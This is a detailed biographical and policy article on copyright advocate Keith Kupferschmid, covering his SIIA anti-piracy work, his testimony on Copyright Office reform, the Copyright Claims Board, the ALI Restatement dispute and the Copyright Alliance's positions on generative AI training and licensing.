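# Keith Kupferschmid: copyright lawyer, policy advocate and head of the Copyright Alliance

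## Education, government service and the software industry, to 2015

Keith Kupferschmid is an American copyright lawyer and the chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, a Washington non-profit that advocates for copyright owners, from individual artists to large companies and trade bodies. He has run it since October 2015. Before that he worked for 16 years at a trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), and earlier for a law firm and three US government offices. Congressional committees and reporters go to him for the copyright owners' side of an argument, in recent years often about whether AI developers need permission to train models on other people's work. He speaks as an advocate, and has been employed as one by associations with a stake in copyright since about 1999.

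### Copyright and fair use in brief

Copyright protects novels, songs, films, photographs, computer programs and other works of authorship. Protection starts when the author fixes the work in a lasting medium, such as paper or a disk. For a limited time, only the owner may copy the work, distribute copies, adapt it, and perform or display it in public. Anyone else who does so without permission infringes the copyright, unless an exception in the statute applies. The owner can sue for money and for an order to stop. Infringers are liable even if they didn't know they were infringing, though their ignorance can lower the damages. A licence is the owner's permission for a stated use, usually for a fee and on conditions. If a firm buys ten licences for a program and installs it on forty computers, thirty of the copies are infringing.

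Fair use is the best-known exception. The person who did the copying has to raise it as a defence, and the court then weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges look at whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character. A review that quotes a novel does better here than a rival edition of the novel.
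2. The nature of the work. Courts excuse copying from a factual or published work more readily than copying from a creative or unpublished one.
3. The amount taken, in proportion to the whole work. Importance counts as well as length.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. This includes potential markets, such as licensing that the owner has not yet begun to offer.

Judges weigh the four factors together on the facts of each case, with no set formula, so outcomes are hard to predict. Kupferschmid's later argument against unlicensed AI training is about these same factors.

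### Engineering, patents and government posts

Kupferschmid has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the University of Rochester and a law degree from American University's Washington College of Law, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *U.S. Copyright Office* (2015), the printed record of a hearing at which he testified. The earliest dated record of his legal career is *Prior user rights* (Kupferschmid, 1993), a 41-page article in the journal of the American Intellectual Property Law Association. It discusses the right of someone who already uses an invention to keep using it after another person patents it, a right the subtitle calls "the inventor's lottery ticket".

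At the US Patent and Trademark Office (PTO), Kupferschmid handled international and legislative questions in patent and copyright law, according to *Keith M. Kupferschmid*, a profile on the website of STM, a publishers' association. The profile also describes two special assignments. He was Director of Intellectual Property at the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates the country's trade agreements, and a Policy Planning Advisor at the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress. He also practised as an intellectual property attorney at the law firm Finnegan, Henderson, Farabow, Garrett & Dunner. The Copyright Alliance's press biography, *Keith Kupferschmid*, lists the same job titles.

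Neither biography gives dates for these posts or makes clear whether he worked at the law firm before or after his government jobs. The Copyright Alliance's *About Keith Kupferschmid* puts his time at SIIA at 16 years, and he left in 2015, so he held all of these posts before about 1999. He had therefore worked at both the Copyright Office and the PTO well before he asked Congress to consider merging one into the other.

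### SIIA and its anti-piracy programme

SIIA was formed in 1999 by the merger of the Software Publishers Association and the Information Industry Association. According to Kupferschmid, it represented more than 800 companies in 2007; SIIA later put the number at more than 500 in a press release. Its members around the time he left included Google, News Corp., Oracle and Red Hat, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Chris Mohr Joins SIIA*. Those companies may not want the same things from copyright law, since a newspaper publisher sells licences to its articles while a search engine depends on copying other people's pages. Part of Kupferschmid's policy job was to work with a committee of members to settle SIIA's position.

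The other part was enforcement. He supervised SIIA's Anti-Piracy Division, which pursued infringers on behalf of member companies, and spoke for it publicly. In *SIIA Gets Tough on Software Piracy*, Kupferschmid (2007) described a new programme of lawsuits against people who sold illegal software on eBay. Investigators made test purchases and documented the evidence, the affected member approved the case, and SIIA's outside lawyers filed suit, often without a warning letter. SIIA had filed five such suits in a federal court in California and settled three. A seller named Chan, with more than 3,000 completed auctions, agreed to pay $205,000. Two others, Kevin Liu and G. T. Tian, had sold software with a retail value above $750,000 for about $123,000; they paid $100,000 and handed over records of their customers and suppliers. Kupferschmid also wrote that more than 90 percent of software sales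 on eBay were illegal, a "conservative" estimate from SIIA's own research, but he did not explain the method behind it.

Kupferschmid wanted eBay to do more to stop software piracy. In an interview for BetaNews' *eBay and software group butt heads over stopping piracy*, he complained that SIIA kept bringing the company 28 or 30 suggestions and being told that most were impossible. He most wanted eBay to end instant "Buy It Now" sales of software and auctions lasting three days or less. He confirmed that SIIA had discussed suing eBay, probably on a theory of secondary liability, which holds a business responsible for infringement by the people who use its facilities. An eBay spokesperson answered that the company already prevented volume sales and had cut most short auctions. BetaNews looked at about 60 listings for Microsoft Office and found that most were "Buy It Now" offers and three were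 one-day auctions, but none offered more than 50 copies.

Most of the division's cases never went to court. Employees could earn up to $1 million for reporting their own companies, and SIIA then approached the management. Barrett (2008), in *Publishing Company Settles Software Suit With SIIA*, reported between 200 and 250 pending cases, of which Kupferschmid expected to "litigate maybe two". A company that settled typically paid about three times the retail price of the software. The money went to the lawyers, the software maker and further anti-piracy work. Kupferschmid said SIIA collected "millions" a year this way. Fourteen tipsters had shared just over $39,500, or about $2,800 each, which was less than the advertising implied. Barrett was reporting on a $500,000 settlement with Whittiker Legal Publishing, a New York firm whose managers said they had not known they were doing anything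 wrong. Kupferschmid replied that ignorance did not absolve them.

In October 2006 SIIA extended the method from software to text, and this drew more criticism. The market research firm Knowledge Networks had been circulating press packs to its staff, some of which included articles from the Associated Press, United Press International and Reed Elsevier. It paid $300,000 to settle, as Daily Research News' *Knowledge Networks Pays $300,000 Copyright Fine* (2007) reported, and the informant got $6,000. The firm said it had believed the practice was lawful. Scott & Scott LLP's *SIIA's Corporate Content Anti-Piracy Program a New Cause of Concern* objected that many small and medium businesses did not know such sharing might infringe copyright, and that one employee who pasted an article into an internal email could expose a company to a large settlement and a press release about "piracy". Scott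 & Scott is a law firm and its article advised accused companies to hire a lawyer, so it had an interest in raising the alarm. The objection still has some force. Whether fair use covers a press pack depends on a four-factor test, which no judge applied here because Knowledge Networks settled.

### The 2015 testimony on the Copyright Office

By 2015 Kupferschmid was SIIA's general counsel and senior vice president for intellectual property. The House Judiciary Committee was then reviewing all of copyright law, and its record of a September 2014 subcommittee hearing on the Copyright Office includes a written statement from him. On 26 February 2015 he testified in person, as the first of four witnesses. The others were Lisa Dunner for the American Bar Association's intellectual property section, Nancy Mertzel for the American Intellectual Property Law Association, and Robert Brauneis, a law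 professor at George Washington University who had recently spent a year as scholar-in-residence at the Copyright Office.

Copyright owners cannot enforce much without the Copyright Office. Mertzel explained that the owner of a US work must apply to register it, and get either a registration or a refusal, before suing for infringement. Prompt registration makes it possible to recover legal fees, as well as statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of actual loss. The Office also records transfers and licences, a process called recordation, so that prospective buyers can find out who owns a work.

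Kupferschmid told the committee that both systems had fallen far behind. The first 25 results of a registry search for *The Godfather* included neither the film nor the novel. Recordation was still a paper process, much as it had been in the 1870s. Staff examined documents by hand and typed in the data, which took 12 to 18 months to appear. Some SIIA members had stopped registering because it cost too much and they doubted the security of the copies they had to deposit. Newspapers objected that the Library demanded deposits on microfilm, a format the industry was abandoning.

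He blamed the computer systems, the budget and the staffing. The Office had to use the Library's IT, which the Library ran for a library's purposes. Staff had fallen in five years from close to 500 full-time posts to fewer than 400, which is consistent with Dunner's count of 360 employees against an authorised 439. He said that funding fell by over 20 percent between 2010 and 2013, whereas Dunner put the drop in the budget since 2010 at 7.2 percent. FedScoop's *Aging IT threatens innovation at Copyright Office* attributes the 20 percent to appropriations, the money Congress votes. Representative Jerrold Nadler had told the 2014 hearing that appropriations supplied only $17 million of the Office's $45 million, with fees making up the rest. A 20 percent cut in appropriations would therefore reduce the total by less than 10 percent, so Kupferschmid's oral version made the cut sound larger than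 it was.

He asked Congress for more money, a study and a statute. The study would compare three options for the Office: gaining more autonomy within the Library, becoming an independent agency in the executive branch, or moving into the PTO. It would also consider whether the President should appoint the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. He did not commit SIIA to any of these, but he ruled out the status quo. When Nadler pressed him on the Register, he said that presidential appointment would bring transparency and accountability but that some people feared it would put too much power in one person's hands. In the meantime, the statute would give the Office the same operational autonomy as the Congressional Research Service, a research arm of Congress that is also part of the Library. He said the Library has no authority to direct that service's work and must by law assist it.

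Asked who should pay for modernisation, Kupferschmid said both taxpayers and copyright owners should, with owners and users paying higher fees. An advocate for owners might have resisted that concession. Dunner preferred to fund the work through appropriations.

The Authors Guild's *What Is Copyright Office Modernization* called the testimony "remarkably harmonious", and the witnesses did agree on the diagnosis, but they disagreed on remedies. Mertzel argued against a move to the PTO, one of the options on Kupferschmid's list. She said that patent and trademark applicants can support their office through fees, but that the copyright system probably could not fund itself, because everyone who writes or draws anything is a copyright author and the system needs to encourage those people to register. Brauneis went further than Kupferschmid and recommended an independent agency, partly because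 recent court rulings had placed the Library in the executive branch and so put the Office's independent advice to Congress at risk. Kupferschmid said that Congress could make only limited progress on other copyright problems until it fixed the Office, while Brauneis thought it could work on both at the same time.

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California objected that afternoon that more autonomy for the Office would weaken the Library's check on what she called "boneheaded mistakes". In 2010 the Register had recommended against renewing an exemption that let blind readers use text-to-speech software on e-books, and the Librarian of Congress had rejected that recommendation. More recently the Office had declined to renew an exemption for unlocking mobile phones, and Congress had to step in. Kupferschmid doubted that a lack of diverse views had caused those decisions, but he mentioned one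 possible safeguard, which was to replace the single Register with a panel of commissioners like the Federal Trade Commission's.

The Register of Copyrights, Maria Pallante, was not among the witnesses. In her written response, Pallante (2015) cited Kupferschmid's evidence on newspapers and microfilm and asked for an independent agency whose head the President would appoint and the Senate confirm. A month after the hearing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) backed his complaint about the computers. It found serious weaknesses in the Library's IT management that had hindered the Copyright Office's work, and noted that the Library had lacked a permanent chief information officer for over two years.

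No library group had testified either, and when these groups did respond, they accepted the need for better systems but rejected independence. In a letter of 30 September 2015, summarised by the Association of Research Libraries (ARL 2015), the Re:Create Coalition argued that a separate agency would not solve the IT problems and that no consensus for one existed. The letter repeated Lofgren's examples of the blind readers and the phones. The Benton Institute's *ALA president calls for digital transformation of Copyright Office* reported that the president of the American Library Association opposed a later bill on similar grounds, saying the Office needed money and technical expertise, not independence. Brauneis had argued the opposite at the hearing, saying that extra money achieves little for an office with no control over its own systems. GAO's findings fit either view, since poor management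 of an IT department could justify leaving it or repairing it.

Kupferschmid left SIIA for the Copyright Alliance within weeks of the Re:Create letter, when it was still undecided whether the Copyright Office should stay in the Library of Congress. In December 2016, 42 copyright lawyers, scholars and librarians were still urging Congress to keep it there, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Libraries and Copyright* (2016).

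## Leading the Copyright Alliance since 2015

The Copyright Alliance announced Kupferschmid's appointment on 15 September 2015, according to Wikiwand's *Copyright Alliance*. He took over on 1 October, Music Week reported. His predecessor, Sandra Aistars, had left to head an arts and entertainment programme at George Mason University.

The Alliance started in 2007 in opposition to the Digital Freedom Campaign, whose members included the Consumer Electronics Association and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. By 2015 the Alliance's members included Time Warner, Viacom, CBS and Disney, along with more than 40 organisations of artists and creators, according to Next TV's *Copyright Alliance Names Kupferschmid CEO*.

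### Members, money and board

The Alliance is small for a body with such members. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Copyright Alliance* show that it took in $2.10 million and spent $2.11 million in the year to March 2024. Almost 96 percent of the income was listed as "program services", with no breakdown by payer. Individual creators join free, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Mounting Resignations Call into Question Legitimacy of ALI Copyright Restatement*, so organisations presumably supply nearly all of the money. Kupferschmid earned $448,317 that year, plus $66,739 in other compensation. The board had an unpaid chairman, Greg Saphier, and 14 unpaid directors, three of whom served for part of the year. The filings name the directors without listing their employers. Three other boards, of lawyers, academics and creators, advise the staff.

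On taking the job, Kupferschmid wrote in *Embarking On A New Journey With The Copyright Alliance* that the Alliance had "over 15,000 members" in all. In *My Role as CEO of the Copyright Alliance*, Kupferschmid (2017) put the membership at over 1.8 million individual creators and over 13,000 organisations, though the same article also mentions "hundreds of thousands" of individual creators. The jump to 1.8 million within two years probably reflects a different way of counting, such as including everyone who belongs to a member guild. In July 2025 he gave the figures as about two million creators and 15,000 organisations, a modest increase in both.

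"Represents" therefore means that the Alliance argues for these people's copyright interests, not that two million people signed up or approved its positions. One of its press releases ends with a notice that the Alliance's views may not match those of any particular individual or organisation.

In The Capitol Forum's *How Courts Interpret Copyright in the Age of AI* (2025), Kupferschmid said that the Alliance's big companies and individual creators are typically "all on the same page". When they disagree, it is usually over something like moral rights, an author's rights to be credited and to object to distortion of the work. The Alliance then looks for common ground, and if neither side thinks the result is useful, it stays out of the dispute and lets them argue for themselves. He said this happens very rarely. The practice keeps the coalition together, but a writer in dispute with a studio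 over credit can't count on the Alliance's help.

### Three statutes

The Copyright Alliance's biography of Kupferschmid says his work in Congress contributed to three statutes but does not describe his role in any of them.

The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a blanket licence that lets streaming services copy songs, and a collective to administer it. Services used to obtain these "mechanical" licences, which cover a song rather than a particular recording of it, one song at a time. Perlmutter (2026), the current Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* that the reform grew out of a 2015 Copyright Office study. Congress and the Office then spent three years working with interested parties. The Alliance was one of many supporters of the bill, along with songwriters, music publishers, record labels and the large streaming services.

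The Protecting Lawful Streaming Act of 2020, sponsored by Senator Thom Tillis, allowed felony charges against commercial services designed mainly for illegal streaming, but not against their viewers. Running a pirate download site for profit could already be a felony, but streaming the same films had counted as unauthorised performance, which was only a misdemeanour. In 2017 Kupferschmid had asked Congress to raise the penalties for streaming to the level that applied to copying and distribution, and noted that the administration had recommended the change.

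The third statute, the Copyright Alternative in Small-Claims Enforcement (CASE) Act of 2020, created a tribunal called the Copyright Claims Board inside the Copyright Office. Kupferschmid had called for one in 2017, writing that small creators have "rights but no remedies" because a federal lawsuit costs too much. Representative Lamar Smith had asked the Copyright Office to study the problem in 2011, before Kupferschmid joined the Alliance, and the Office's 2013 report included a draft bill that became the basis for the Act. Authors' and photographers' groups also campaigned for it.

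### The small-claims tribunal

The Board opened in June 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026) explains how a claim runs:

1. The claimant pays $40 and fills in an online form.
2. The Board checks that the claim is within its powers and states a case. If not, the claimant gets two chances to amend it, of 30 days each.
3. The claimant has 90 days to deliver the papers formally to the respondent, a step called service.
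4. The respondent has 60 days to opt out. If the respondent does so, the case ends, and the claimant can only sue in federal court.
5. Otherwise the claimant pays another $60, the parties exchange documents and submit written testimony, and three copyright specialists decide, sometimes after a video hearing.

The Board can award no more than $30,000 per case. Statutory damages are limited to $15,000 per work (Feng, 2026, *Wallace Feng Discusses Recent Statistics from the U.S. Copyright Claims Board*). A claimant who asks for $5,000 or less can choose a simpler track before a single officer. Through the end of 2025, awards averaged about $3,800 on the standard track and $3,000 on the simpler one. The Board cannot order infringers to stop unless they agree to. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to bear the expense of going to federal court, which the Board was meant to help claimants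 avoid.

By the end of March 2026 claimants had filed 1,920 claims, according to the Copyright Claims Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs April 2026* (2026). The main outcomes were:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Dismissed after the Board's initial check | 787 |
| Dismissed for lack of valid proof of service | 272 |
| Respondent opted out | 168 |
| Settled | 155 |
| Withdrawn, settlement unknown | 154 |
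| Decided after a contest | 25 |
| Decided by default | 22 |

Fewer than 3 percent of claims had produced a ruling. Two-thirds of claimants had no lawyer, which helps explain why so many failed at the first two stages. Re:Create (2025), the coalition that had opposed an independent Copyright Office, instead saw some of the dismissals as a sign of weak claims.

The most serious objection is that a respondent who ignores the papers loses the right to a jury trial and can lose the case by default. The Authors Alliance, which is separate from Kupferschmid's Copyright Alliance, told the Copyright Office that respondents may never have heard of the Board and may mistake its papers for a scam. It cited a case in Washington State in which the Board had to accept service by publication, a public notice instead of personal delivery, and then ruled by default.

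By April 2025, 21 of the Board's 35 rulings were defaults, compared with a default rate of 7 percent for copyright cases in federal court, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition raises concerns about the effectiveness of the Copyright Claims Board*. The Copyright Office replied that the 7 percent is a share of all cases filed, and that the Board's rate on the same basis is about 1 percent. The Office's arithmetic is right, but the objection still holds because nearly half of the Board's rulings still come from cases that the respondent did not contest. These respondents have some protection, since the Board must test the claimant's evidence and consider defences such as fair use even when nobody raises them, which federal courts generally do not do in default cases. The Alliance maintains that the opt-out system "is working as intended".

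Claimants have the opposite complaint, that respondents can opt out. One whose opponent had done so asked the Office, "What kind of justice is this?" A large platform can afford federal court and knows that most claimants can't, so it has a good reason to opt out. About a third of respondents do. Congress could not easily make the tribunal compulsory, because several commenters think it is constitutional only if respondents can opt out.

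Re:Create also objected to the cost. Over two years the Board had awarded about $75,000 on a budget of about $5.4 million. The Alliance answered that the cost "has no bearing on its true value". This is a weak reply because Congress could spend the same money helping creators another way. The settlements are better evidence of the Board's value. The Alliance also said its members had found that the mere possibility of a claim makes infringers negotiate, but that evidence is anecdotal.

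The flood of abusive claims that critics also predicted has not happened. Regulations limit a claimant to 30 cases a year, and the Copyright Office found little bad-faith use. Delay has been a bigger problem. Cases that ended in a ruling took 518 days on average, whereas the Senate Judiciary Committee had hoped for six months to a year. The Alliance reported that some creators had begun to doubt whether claims were worth bringing, and suggested that one officer should normally decide each case instead of three. The Office recommended a similar change to Congress in February 2026. The Office concluded that the Board is "working well" overall, but the Office runs the Board, and only one of the 23 comments it received came from a party to a case.

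### The Copyright Office after 2015

Modernising the Copyright Office was Kupferschmid's first priority when he joined the Alliance, as it had been in his 2015 testimony. By 2017 he wanted the Office to have more control over its IT, budget and staffing "immediately", a smaller change than full independence from the Library of Congress. He later joined the Library's public committee on modernisation. The Office is still part of the Library, but it has since launched a new online system for public records, and in May 2026 it had about 450 full-time employees, up from fewer than 400 in 2015.

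In May 2025 a dispute over the President's power overtook the debate about the Library of Congress's power. President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May and the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, two days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Terminates US Copyright Office Director in New Shakeup* (2025) reported. The Copyright Office had just published a report on AI training. Kupferschmid told NPR's Limbong (2025) that Perlmutter "was beloved, no matter whether you agreed with her or not".

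Perlmutter sued and has stayed in the job. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove her as Register while the case continues, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the President has the power to remove the Register. If he does, separating the Copyright Office from the Library of Congress would not be enough to make its advice to Congress independent.

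### The American Law Institute dispute

Six days after Perlmutter's dismissal, Kupferschmid resigned from a project of the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. ALI publishes Restatements, which summarise an area of law and are often cited by judges, though they do not bind courts. Five law professors, called Reporters and led by Christopher Sprigman of New York University, had been drafting one on copyright since 2014. Kupferschmid was the Alliance's liaison to the project, so he could comment on drafts but not vote.

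In a statement from the Copyright Alliance (2025), he said the Reporters "routinely disregarded" comments from the Copyright Office, judges and other experts. He said this produced a "restrictive and warped view of copyright" that focused on unusual decisions limiting protection. He and 13 others made much the same criticism in a joint letter, *ALI Resignation Letter* (Arato, Cendali and colleagues, 2025). The Alliance later said that courts should not rely on the sections on fair use, secondary liability and fixation (the rule about when a work exists in lasting form).

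ALI's members approved the final sections on 20 May, four days after Kupferschmid resigned. In *Restating Copyright*, Sprigman, Gervais and colleagues answered that they had considered more than 250 written comments and revised practically every section. Members had proposed 13 substantive amendments over the years. The Reporters accepted two, compromised on four and opposed six, all of which the members voted down. The proposer withdrew the remaining one. When Senators Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff took up the complaint in February 2026, they cited a blog post by Kupferschmid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senators Attack Objectivity of ALI's New Copyright Restatement* (2026). ALI's director, Wood (2026), replied that the text describes competing views and acknowledges contrary authority where reasonable people disagree.

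The two sides also count the resignations differently. Kupferschmid said about half of the advisers and liaisons had left or were leaving, and the Alliance later said over a third. Wood counted 23 resignations among more than 180 participants, or about 13 percent, but over 120 of those participants belonged to a consultative group of ALI members. The 23 make up just under 40 percent of the roughly 60 advisers and liaisons who served over the decade, so "over a third" is fair and "half" looks high. Six of the 23 were liaisons, out of only about half a dozen on the project.

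Kupferschmid's complaint is more credible because four copyright professors, including Jane Ginsburg and David Nimmer, resigned in the same week and called the text "revisionist". Alone, a trade group's objection to a text that favours narrower copyright would not count for much. Perlmutter had also raised concerns about the process in 2021. The Reporters' figures show that they heard their critics, but a fair process can still produce a text that misstates the law. Only a comparison of each section with the case law could settle whether this text does.

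### The Cox decision

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability for copyright infringement, ruling unanimously for Cox Communications, an internet provider. Record labels led by Sony Music had sued Cox for doing too little about customers who downloaded pirated music, and a jury had found it liable. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a company is now liable for contributing to other people's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. It must have either encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that other routes to liability should remain open.

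In a response published by the Copyright Alliance (2026) that day, Kupferschmid called the decision "deeply disappointing" and said it upended decades of precedent. He also said it applied narrowly, to internet providers that do not copy, distribute or host infringing material. The RIAA (2026), the record labels' trade association, described the ruling's limits in almost the same words. Copyright owners have an interest in that reading, since their future cases against other platforms may depend on it. Lawyers were less reassuring in Bloomberg Law's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), saying that the opinion's broad language drastically restricts platforms' liability, though it does not make them immune.

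He had more support for his complaint about precedent. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion* (2026) reported that Perlmutter called how quickly the Court discarded it "shocking". Kupferschmid also argued that the Court had given too little weight to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That statute shields internet providers from damages if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that is unlikely to be liable has less reason to meet those conditions.

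Internet providers welcomed the ruling as a protection for their customers. USTelecom's *SCOTUS Protects Internet Access in Cox V. Sony Decision* (2026) says the lower court's decision had threatened providers with "unprecedented and costly" liability. A provider facing that risk might disconnect a whole household over one person's downloads. The ruling could also affect online marketplaces such as eBay, which Kupferschmid had once discussed suing on behalf of SIIA. If SIIA now sued eBay for contributing to its sellers' piracy, it would have to prove that eBay encouraged the illegal sales or tailored its service to them.

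## How generative AI became a main subject of the Alliance's work

In 2017 Kupferschmid was asking Congress for a small-claims tribunal, heavier penalties for illegal streaming and a better-run Copyright Office. By October 2023 his members had become worried about generative AI. The Copyright Alliance (2023) told the Copyright Office that no issue in the Alliance's 16-year history, except online piracy, had interested members more.

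Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video on request. To train one, a developer copies a large collection of existing works and uses the copies to adjust the model. The Alliance limited its comments to these systems, excluding older, analytical AI, which finds patterns or classifies data.

### The 2023 filings

The Copyright Office had begun a study of AI that August, which led to the report it published just before Perlmutter's dismissal in 2025. The Office received more than ten thousand comments. The Alliance filed its own on 30 October and replied to others on 6 December.

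In its October filing, the Copyright Alliance described its members' shared position as support for "responsible, respectful, and ethical development and use of AI", and Kupferschmid has said much the same since. The filing described novelists using AI to get past writer's block, disabled artists doing work they could not do before, and illustrators generating large backgrounds for their own drawings. Some members, including Adobe, Oracle and the picture agency Getty, also build generative AI. The Alliance praised Adobe's image generator, Firefly, as an example of AI trained on material that the developer owned or licensed. A licensing requirement could benefit a company like Adobe, because competitors that had copied pictures from the web without paying would face new costs.

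Its main complaint was that developers trained on copyrighted works without permission or payment, and that the output could replace those works in the market. It wanted the Office to look at the whole process of "ingestion", including cases where an organisation collects and sorts works but never trains a model itself. It also described harm on a smaller scale. A user can fine-tune an image generator (train it further for a narrow purpose) with only 20 or 30 pictures by one artist. Some artists reported that people had done this to them in retaliation for criticising AI.

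The Alliance proposed voluntary licensing as the remedy. It said new agreements were appearing every day and bringing some copyright owners extra income, but conceded that developers had not licensed the vast majority of the works they used.

The Alliance also objected to calling books, music and photographs "data". Copyright does not protect facts, so calling a novel "data" makes it sound free to take. For a similar reason, the Alliance asked the Copyright Office not to write that AI systems "learn" or "create".

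The Alliance reported that some artists kept AI out of their work for clients because they were unsure whether copyright would protect work made with it. A federal court held in 2023 that copyright requires a human author, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025, according to Giella (2026) in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*.

Several AI companies and advocacy groups had told the Office that earlier court decisions made training fair use. In its December reply, the Copyright Alliance (2023) reviewed those decisions and argued that none of them made all AI training fair use. It said that courts should apply the four fair use factors to each case and that existing law was adequate for this. Meta had argued that training requires amounts of material that "cannot reasonably be individually licensed". The Alliance replied that some developers had succeeded without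 copying the web indiscriminately.

Neither side wanted Congress to rewrite copyright law, presumably because each expected to win in court. OpenAI told the Office that legislation would be premature, and Google said the courts should rule first.

### Piracy and AI together

In the written *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid*, Kupferschmid (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee on 16 July 2025 that online piracy and generative AI were the two copyright issues of most interest to his members. The Alliance had ranked them the same way in 2023. His new argument was that the two had become a single problem, because lawsuits had revealed that some AI companies trained on pirated books.

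He described three overlapping ways in which developers obtained such copies:

- They downloaded them from shadow libraries, which are online collections of books and articles copied without permission. Kupferschmid dislikes the term because, as he told The Capitol Forum, "these are not really libraries".
- They scraped websites with automated programs, or used collections that others had scraped, and picked up pirated copies along with everything else.
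- They used torrents, a form of file-sharing in which a computer often uploads pieces of a file to other people while downloading it. Uploading distributes the work as well as copying it, and he called redistribution on this scale "possibly criminal".

Linking the two subjects also let him use the evidence on piracy that his side had gathered over many years, though some of it fits AI poorly. He cited a 2019 study that put the cost of digital video piracy at no less than $29.2 billion a year in lost US revenue. That figure covers people watching films without paying, so Congress can't use it to estimate what AI training costs authors.

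### The campaign and the counts

The Alliance now runs an AI campaign under the slogan "Strong IP, Strong AI". Its website menu, shown above *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), has an AI section with pages for the campaign, licensing deals and court cases, and also offers an "AI Copyright Alert". IPWatchdog reported that in early 2026 the Alliance joined "Stealing Isn't Innovation", an advertising campaign backed by more than 1,000 artists, organisations and other creators. The Alliance and the Association of American Publishers hosted a forum that included a panel called "Licensing Is a Win-Win", which Publishers Weekly covered.

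The licensing list supports Kupferschmid's claim that a market for training material already exists. In October 2025 the Copyright Alliance (2025) said the list contained "dozens" of agreements, and named the Associated Press, Condé Nast and News Corp among the owners with deals or licensing schemes. In an op-ed published in DC Journal that year, Kupferschmid put the number of deals at "hundreds (if not thousands)". The list may leave out confidential deals, which would explain some of the gap. Neither number measures how much of a typical model's training material is licensed, which matters more to the argument that developers can license what they need.

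The number of lawsuits rose quickly. Kupferschmid spoke of about 50 pending cases in July 2025. By the end of February 2026, more than 80 had been filed in total, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026). Copyright owners filed at least ten more in March, and by June Kupferschmid was writing of "over 100". Harfield counted eight new cases in November. The July figure covers only pending cases, while the later totals include every case filed, so comparing them somewhat overstates the growth.

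His own writing followed the lawsuits, and six of the ten newest posts on his Copyright Alliance author page in November 2026 were about AI. Four of those six were one series on pirated copies used to train AI, so the count slightly understates the range of his interests. He was also writing about politicians' use of creative works and about copyright in safety standards.

### What he asks of lawmakers

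In September 2025 the White House science office asked which federal rules were holding back AI. Kupferschmid signed the Copyright Alliance's answer, which was that copyright is not one of them. He asked the government to:

- create no copyright exception for AI
- leave fair use to the courts, case by case
- let owners and developers negotiate licences in a free market, either directly or through voluntary organisations that license many owners' works together
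- reject any opt-out system, under which developers could use a work unless its owner objected
- make developers keep records of the unlicensed works they train on and, where appropriate, publish them in searchable form.

The last request is for a new legal duty, so he does not want the law left entirely as it is. The exception is reasonable because a novelist who doesn't know whether a developer used her book can't sue or ask for payment. The duty would apply only to unlicensed works, which would give developers another reason to buy licences.

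His objections to opt-outs are mostly practical. Developers find it hard to remove a work from a model they have already trained. Owners can't attach an objection to every copy, since one song may be on a streaming service, in the background of a stranger's video and on a lyrics page. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a site. It applies to web addresses rather than individual works, and developers can ignore it. Using it may also remove the site from search results, which most owners would not want.

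The Alliance has changed its arguments more than its demands. In 2023 it told the Copyright Office that copyright empowers marginalised and underrepresented communities. In 2025 it told the Trump White House that copyright is a foundation of American "dominance" in AI. It also applied the administration's description of high-quality data as a "national strategic asset" to creative works, though it kept the word "data" in quotation marks.

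Kupferschmid accepts that some training may not need a licence. In July 2025 President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to license everything. "We don't disagree with that," Kupferschmid told The Capitol Forum, adding that fair use exists to sort out what needs a licence.

### The bills in Congress

AI and the blocking of foreign pirate sites took up most of Congress's copyright work in 2025, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress*. Five proposals deal directly with AI training:

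| Proposal | What it would do | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners obtain developers' training records by subpoena | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 and the House in January 2026 |
| COPIED Act | Create civil liability for training on some copyrighted material | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Create civil liability for training on copyrighted material | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
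| CLEAR Act | Make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Declare that unlicensed training is not fair use, and override state AI laws | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Giella described four of these bills in late November 2026, all but the CLEAR Act, and reported that courts were still applying existing copyright doctrine to AI because Congress had passed no AI-specific law. *2025 Developments* (2025), a review in the Copyright Society's journal, records the COPIED Act's referral to committee. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which campaigns for intellectual property rights, welcomed the CLEAR Act when Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

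The Copyright Alliance welcomed the TRAIN Act as a response to an "appalling lack of transparency". The bill's subpoena would give copyright owners some of what Kupferschmid had asked the White House for, but they would have to request the records instead of searching a public list.

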